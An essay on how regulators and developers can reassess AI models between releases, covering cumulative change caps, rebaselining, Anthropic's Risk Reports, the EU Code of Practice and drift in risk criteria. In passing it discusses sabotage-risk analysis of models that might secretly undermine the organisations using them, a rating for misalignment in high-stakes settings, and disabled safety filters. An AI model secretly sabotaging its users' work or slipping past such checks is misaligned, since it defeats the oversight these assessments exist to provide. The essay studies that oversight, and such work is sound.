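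Starting a new product line can have the same effect as splitting. If the total change is tracked by brand name, a developer can update an existing model, release it under a new name and start again from zero. Anthropic's rule avoided this by comparing any new model with the last one the company had comprehensively assessed, regardless of product line. A regulator could do the same by asking which earlier model a developer started from and what it has changed since, whatever the new model is called.

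A developer can also avoid counting a change by classifying it as exempt. Under the FAA's guidance, for example, a change classified as minor is automatically not significant. An AI developer might similarly describe a new tool as a product feature, or a looser filter as a fix for needless refusals. Either description may be true, and the change may still make the model more dangerous. A complete list of changes since the last full assessment, including those the developer considers harmless, would let a reviewer check the classifications.

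The choice of tests can also cause errors. If staff don't try hard to bring out a model's abilities, the measured gain is too small and the next assessment comes too late. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its testing had lacked some techniques, which could have had this effect, although the company thought the risk was low. Better techniques can also raise the scores of the new model and the starting model by the same proportion. The ratio between the scores then stays the same even though both models have become more useful to an attacker, so reviewers need to reassess the starting model as well.

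### Dangerous changes below the limit

The right limit depends on how close the last assessed model was to being dangerous. A cap of 4x on the increase in effective compute leaves room for error if a model would become dangerous only after a 10x increase, but if 3x would be enough, the cap would allow a dangerous release without a new assessment. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if an assessment found a model only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could restrict further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were in place.

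That adjustment works only if developers can estimate how close a model is to being dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the 6x buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought it might need numerical predictions later.

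Capabilities don't always improve smoothly. Hacking ability, for example, rose sharply from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A jump in one ability raises an average over many abilities by much less. A cap, like any comparison, also misses new faults that no test covers.

A single small change can also do serious harm. Loosening one filter, for example, might leave every general score the same but give users access to instructions for making a weapon. A limit on total change low enough to catch this would require a full assessment of almost every release. Reviewers therefore still need to look at what has changed in each version and order a full assessment when a change is dangerous in itself, even if the total is still small.

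## Repeating the full assessment at set intervals

Under a cumulative cap, reviewers repeat the full assessment once the measured change gets too large. They can also repeat it on a schedule, for example every six months, however little the model seems to have changed. They then use the newly assessed model as the reference for later comparisons, a step known as rebaselining.

A schedule protects against mistakes in what reviewers measure. Under a cap, a fault that no test covers adds nothing to the running total, so it can last indefinitely. On a fixed date, reviewers have to reconsider which harms are possible and how people now use the model, and they may notice something they missed before.

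### What reviewers must do afresh

A full assessment requires more than running last year's tests on this year's model. Reviewers have to redo four parts of the work, although they can reuse some material in each.

| Part | What reviewers do afresh | What they can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | Work out how the current model could cause serious harm, given its present tools and users | Research on how attacks work, if it is still current |
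| Tests | Test the current version with up-to-date methods, including expert and open-ended testing | Test questions that are still hard enough and have not leaked into training |
| Evidence on safeguards | Attack the filters and check the access controls as they now run | Records of past attacks and incidents |
| Judgment of acceptable risk | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The criterion, but not the earlier verdict |

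Evidence about the same model can usually be reused while it is recent. In February 2026, Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would secretly undermine the work of an organisation using it. Later that month it published a broader report whose sabotage section has almost the same outline, so staff probably reused much of the analysis. That did little harm, because the model was the same and the evidence was only weeks old. By this standard, the chemical weapons part of the Opus 4.8 review was not a full assessment, because it used red-teamers' findings on a different model, Mythos Preview.

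Experience with earlier models is harder to classify. Anthropic uses it in both of its 2026 Risk Reports to argue that a new model is unlikely to have dangerous goals that nobody has detected. The February report has an appendix on Opus 4.6's "continuity with past models". The August report lists it as one of four arguments against severe, widespread misalignment. Others concern how Anthropic trained the new models and how they did in its alignment assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts most of the argument from experience but fears that Anthropic relies too heavily on part of it.

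Experience with earlier models is reasonable evidence if reviewers treat it as one argument among several. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the new model resembles the old ones. If Anthropic repeated it in every report without checking that resemblance again, confidence in an early model could pass from each version to the next, much as equivalence does in a predicate chain.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

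Anthropic has promised regular Risk Reports since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each report must cover every model available to the public on its coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic has found that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports.

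For every model covered, Anthropic must set out its test results and safeguards, analyse the remaining risk from each threat, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. These requirements closely match the four parts of a full assessment. But the policy doesn't specify how recent the tests must be, and Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Grouping avoids a lot of repetition, but staff must then decide how similar two models have to be, which brings back a comparison with no stated margin.

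Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026, the first under the new policy, covers four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. Most of the analysis is about Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. For known weapons, Anthropic also examined Sonnet 4, its most capable model with only the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. This was sensible because a less capable model can be more dangerous if its safeguards are weaker. The report covers other models much more briefly.

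Anthropic acknowledges that the Risk Report's account of what the models can do often "draws heavily" on their system cards. The report mainly adds an analysis of the safeguards and an overall judgment for each threat, so gaps in a system card can carry over into it. If staff skipped expert tests at release, as they did for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the gap would remain unless they ran those tests for the next Risk Report, and the policy doesn't require them to.

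### What the second report revised

The second report followed on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. According to thezvi, almost all of its 186 pages were meaningfully new. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that the argument about sabotage, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, had been rebuilt on eight claims instead of February's four. The analysis centred on Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release.

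The most useful case for judging this remedy involves disabled safety filters and has little to do with differences between models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors did not screen them well enough to exclude someone who wanted such help.

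Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February report. Staff later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic concluded in August that its models had posed a low risk in February, rather than the very low risk it had reported at the time.

A comparison with the predecessor could hardly have found this fault, because the filters were off for both versions. A fixed reference from after May 2025 would have had the same problem. Reviewers had to assess again who could access the models and what barriers they faced. The schedule may not have led to the discovery, since Anthropic had restored the filters by April, but it gave the company a set occasion to correct its earlier conclusion publicly.

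Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior staff disagreed about the change. A formula based on test scores might well have left the rating unchanged.

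Even this report fell short of a full assessment in places. Model 2 had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a public release. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft, the model criticised one section as more reassuring than the company's records supported. Anthropic called the criticism fair and said it would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but published the report anyway. A deadline ensures that the assessment happens, but it can also mean that the assessment is published unfinished.

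### Releases between two reports

A schedule alone can't deal with a sudden jump. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about six weeks after the first Risk Report, and described "a striking leap" in its scores on many tests. Waiting until August to analyse it would have been reckless, so the schedule needed an additional trigger. It had one in this case, and Anthropic published a separate risk report on the model in April.

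Under the current wording, a public release requires a new risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than all those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes Opus 4.7 as a meaningful upgrade that beat Opus 4.6 on several important benchmarks but fell short of Mythos Preview. A release like that needs no separate analysis, because Anthropic had already publicly analysed a stronger model.

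Unlike version 2.2 of the policy, the current version doesn't require the earlier model to have had a comprehensive assessment, so a model reviewed mainly by comparison can raise the threshold for the next one. Anthropic skipped the expert tests on weapons for Opus 5, but the model's system card still counts as a public analysis. The next model would therefore have to be significantly more capable than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 to trigger a new analysis. This hardly raised the threshold because Opus 5 was so close to Mythos 5, but the policy's wording would allow larger increases.

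The schedule limits how long a public model can go without being covered in a Risk Report, because each report must cover every public model, including those that triggered nothing. The wait can still be longer than six months. If the coverage date is 30 days before publication and the next report appears six months after publication, a model released the day after the coverage date is first covered about seven months later. Opus 5 came out shortly after the August report's coverage date, so its first Risk Report might not appear until mid-February 2027.

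Between full assessments, system cards can repeat the last report's conclusion. In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the alignment risk as "low" and referred readers to the August report for the reason. Neither model existed in its released form on that report's coverage date.

### How many versions pass between assessments

Suppose a developer releases a new version every six weeks and reviewers finish a full assessment of version 1 as it comes out. If the next assessment is due after six months, or 26 weeks, versions 2 to 5 will come out first, in weeks 6, 12, 18 and 24. Version 2 will have been in use for 20 weeks by the time the assessment is due. For the last 20 of the 26 weeks, the newest version will not have had a full assessment of its own.

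A shorter interval reduces this exposure but takes more of the reviewers' time. The EU Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for evaluating most risks. The table uses that figure for testing and leaves out the time needed to analyse safeguards and write the report.

| Time between full assessments | Versions released in between | Share of the time the newest version is fully assessed | Share of the time spent testing |
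|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (every release) | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 months | 2 | 46% | 31% |
| 6 months | 4 | 23% | 15% |
| 12 months | 8 | 12% | 8% |

These figures assume that reviewers finish before version 1 is released. If they start on the day of release and need four weeks, their results arrive two weeks before version 2. On a six-month cycle, the newest version would then have a completed full assessment for two weeks out of 26, or about 8% of the time. Developers can therefore reduce the exposure considerably, without doing more full assessments, by timing each one to end just before a major release.

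Assessing every release in full would remove the exposure, but testing would take up two-thirds of the year, and any delay would run into the next release. Test quality would probably suffer too, as it did under the three-month interval that Anthropic abandoned in 2024.

Outside review adds further delay. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models, published its reviews of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR saved some time on its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by reusing evidence from its previous review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

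The wait was longer for the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the coverage date. The delay allowed a deeper review than outsiders can usually manage, because METR examined extensive non-public data. But by the time the review appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the models it covered were no longer the newest.

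The number of versions is also a poor measure of how much the models have changed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-month interval covers as much progress as a year did before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although he accepted that the company's redactions made them harder to check. A regulator that fixes an interval in law would need a way to shorten it when development speeds up.

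Reviewers could also run the full assessment whenever a specified event occurs. In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it or using it internally. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could then block training or release. This assessment would come before the exposure begins. But it could only predict what the model will be able to do, so reviewers would still have to test the finished version, and small updates to existing models would still need scheduled assessments.

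### Other fixed cycles

The EU Code of Practice also requires developers to repeat the full risk assessment process at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, and to send the AI Office an updated Model Report based on the results. Apart from the exemption for models similarly safe to a reference model, a developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month.

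The second exception would apply often. With a release every six weeks, the next version is less than a month away about 70% of the time. This exception should do little harm as long as each new version really is more capable, because a clearly more capable model needs the full process itself. The exception for unchanged models is riskier, since users can still find new ways around an old model's filters. To address this, the Code separately requires the developer to update the report early if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

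European medical devices have a much longer cycle. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, the certificate that lets a manufacturer sell a higher-risk device lasts at most five years. To renew it, the manufacturer needs a reassessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check devices. Between reassessments, notified bodies audit manufacturers at least once a year.

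The most useful feature of this system for AI is the list that a manufacturer submits at renewal. The list must include all changes to the originally approved device, even those not yet reported, along with what the manufacturer has learned from the device's use and any advances in medical knowledge. Reviewers can therefore see how much the device has changed since the original approval as well as since the last renewal. The five-year interval would be far too long for AI models, because at one release every six weeks, 43 versions would come out in that time.

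Annual audits of AI developers begin in Illinois in 2028. How well a yearly audit guards against cumulative drift depends on what the auditor examines. If auditors judge the current models' risks for themselves, the audit can serve as a full assessment. If they check only whether the developer followed its own safety plan, successive models could drift a long way while the developer passed every audit. Anthropic's policy includes a compliance review of this kind, in which a third party checks roughly once a year whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The policy explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review.

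### Accepting past drift as normal

The main objection to rebaselining is that each new reference can include earlier decline. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests at its first full assessment, and later versions are allowed to fall up to 3 points below the reference. Six months later the current version refuses 92.5%, so reviewers accept it and make it the new reference. At the next two assessments the rate is 90% and then 87.5%, each within 3 points of the previous reference. After 18 months the refusal rate has fallen 7.5 points without exceeding the margin at any assessment, because reviewers compared each version only with the reference from six months earlier.

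Reviewers in a full assessment are supposed to judge the model's risk in its own right, but they have to decide what counts as acceptable, and the last accepted model is an obvious guide. Anthropic's policy encourages comparison with the recent past in one respect. In each Risk Report, the company must explain how its safeguards have changed since the previous report, but it doesn't have to compare them with those in the first.

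Reviewers can also change the criterion. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups useful help with novel chemical or biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reworded the threshold in May to cover only models that can replace scarce experts, and by August it thought its models might give the relevant groups significant help but found that they did not meet the reworded threshold.

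In both the February and August reports, the official result was that the models had not crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's view of how much the models could help had changed considerably. The old threshold, which covered significant help, might have caught this change, but the rewording let the company carry on.

The usual solution is an absolute criterion, a limit that does not depend on the previous model. In the refusal example, if every model had to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, a model that refused 87.5% would fail the fourth assessment regardless of the previous model's rate.

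Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has a partly fixed baseline of this kind. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. The comparison includes the fastest pace the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly to the research. This means a gradual speed-up since then can't replace that earlier pace as the baseline. But in July Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. The company reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating.

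People can still disagree about whether a model meets an absolute criterion. In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The clearest tests might have settled the question, but they had become so easy that they could no longer measure further gains.

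A criterion also needs a consequence. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Without such a commitment, ratings can rise from "very low" to "low", and perhaps further, while releases continue. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identifies flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

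Developers need some flexibility to change their rules, because a limit set years in advance may block a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. In his commentary on the August report, thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. He objects to loosening rules too readily, especially when a release is pending. As a modest safeguard, developers could judge the current models under both the old and new wording in the first report after any change. This would take little work and would let readers see whether the models or the rule had changed.

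Reviewers can also keep results from older references and publish them beside those of the current model. In the refusal example, they would report 87.5% next to 95%, 92.5% and 90%. Anyone could still accept the lower rate, but they would have to accept the whole 7.5-point decline openly instead of a third of it at a time.

The work grows with each cycle. With two full assessments a year, a developer would have ten reference models after five years and would have to run every new test on all of them to keep the series complete. To reduce the work, the developer could keep only the first reference model and whichever later one did best on each measure. Comparing new models with both would reveal gradual decline as well as the loss of later improvements, as in Feng and colleagues' simulations.

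Tests that involve people are much harder to repeat. A developer can't rerun a 2025 uplift trial in 2028 under the same conditions, because new participants will have more experience with AI and the other tools available to them will have improved. The old result is still worth publishing, but reviewers can't treat the difference between the two trials as a measure of how the model has changed. For risks measured this way, they have to rely mainly on the absolute criterion.
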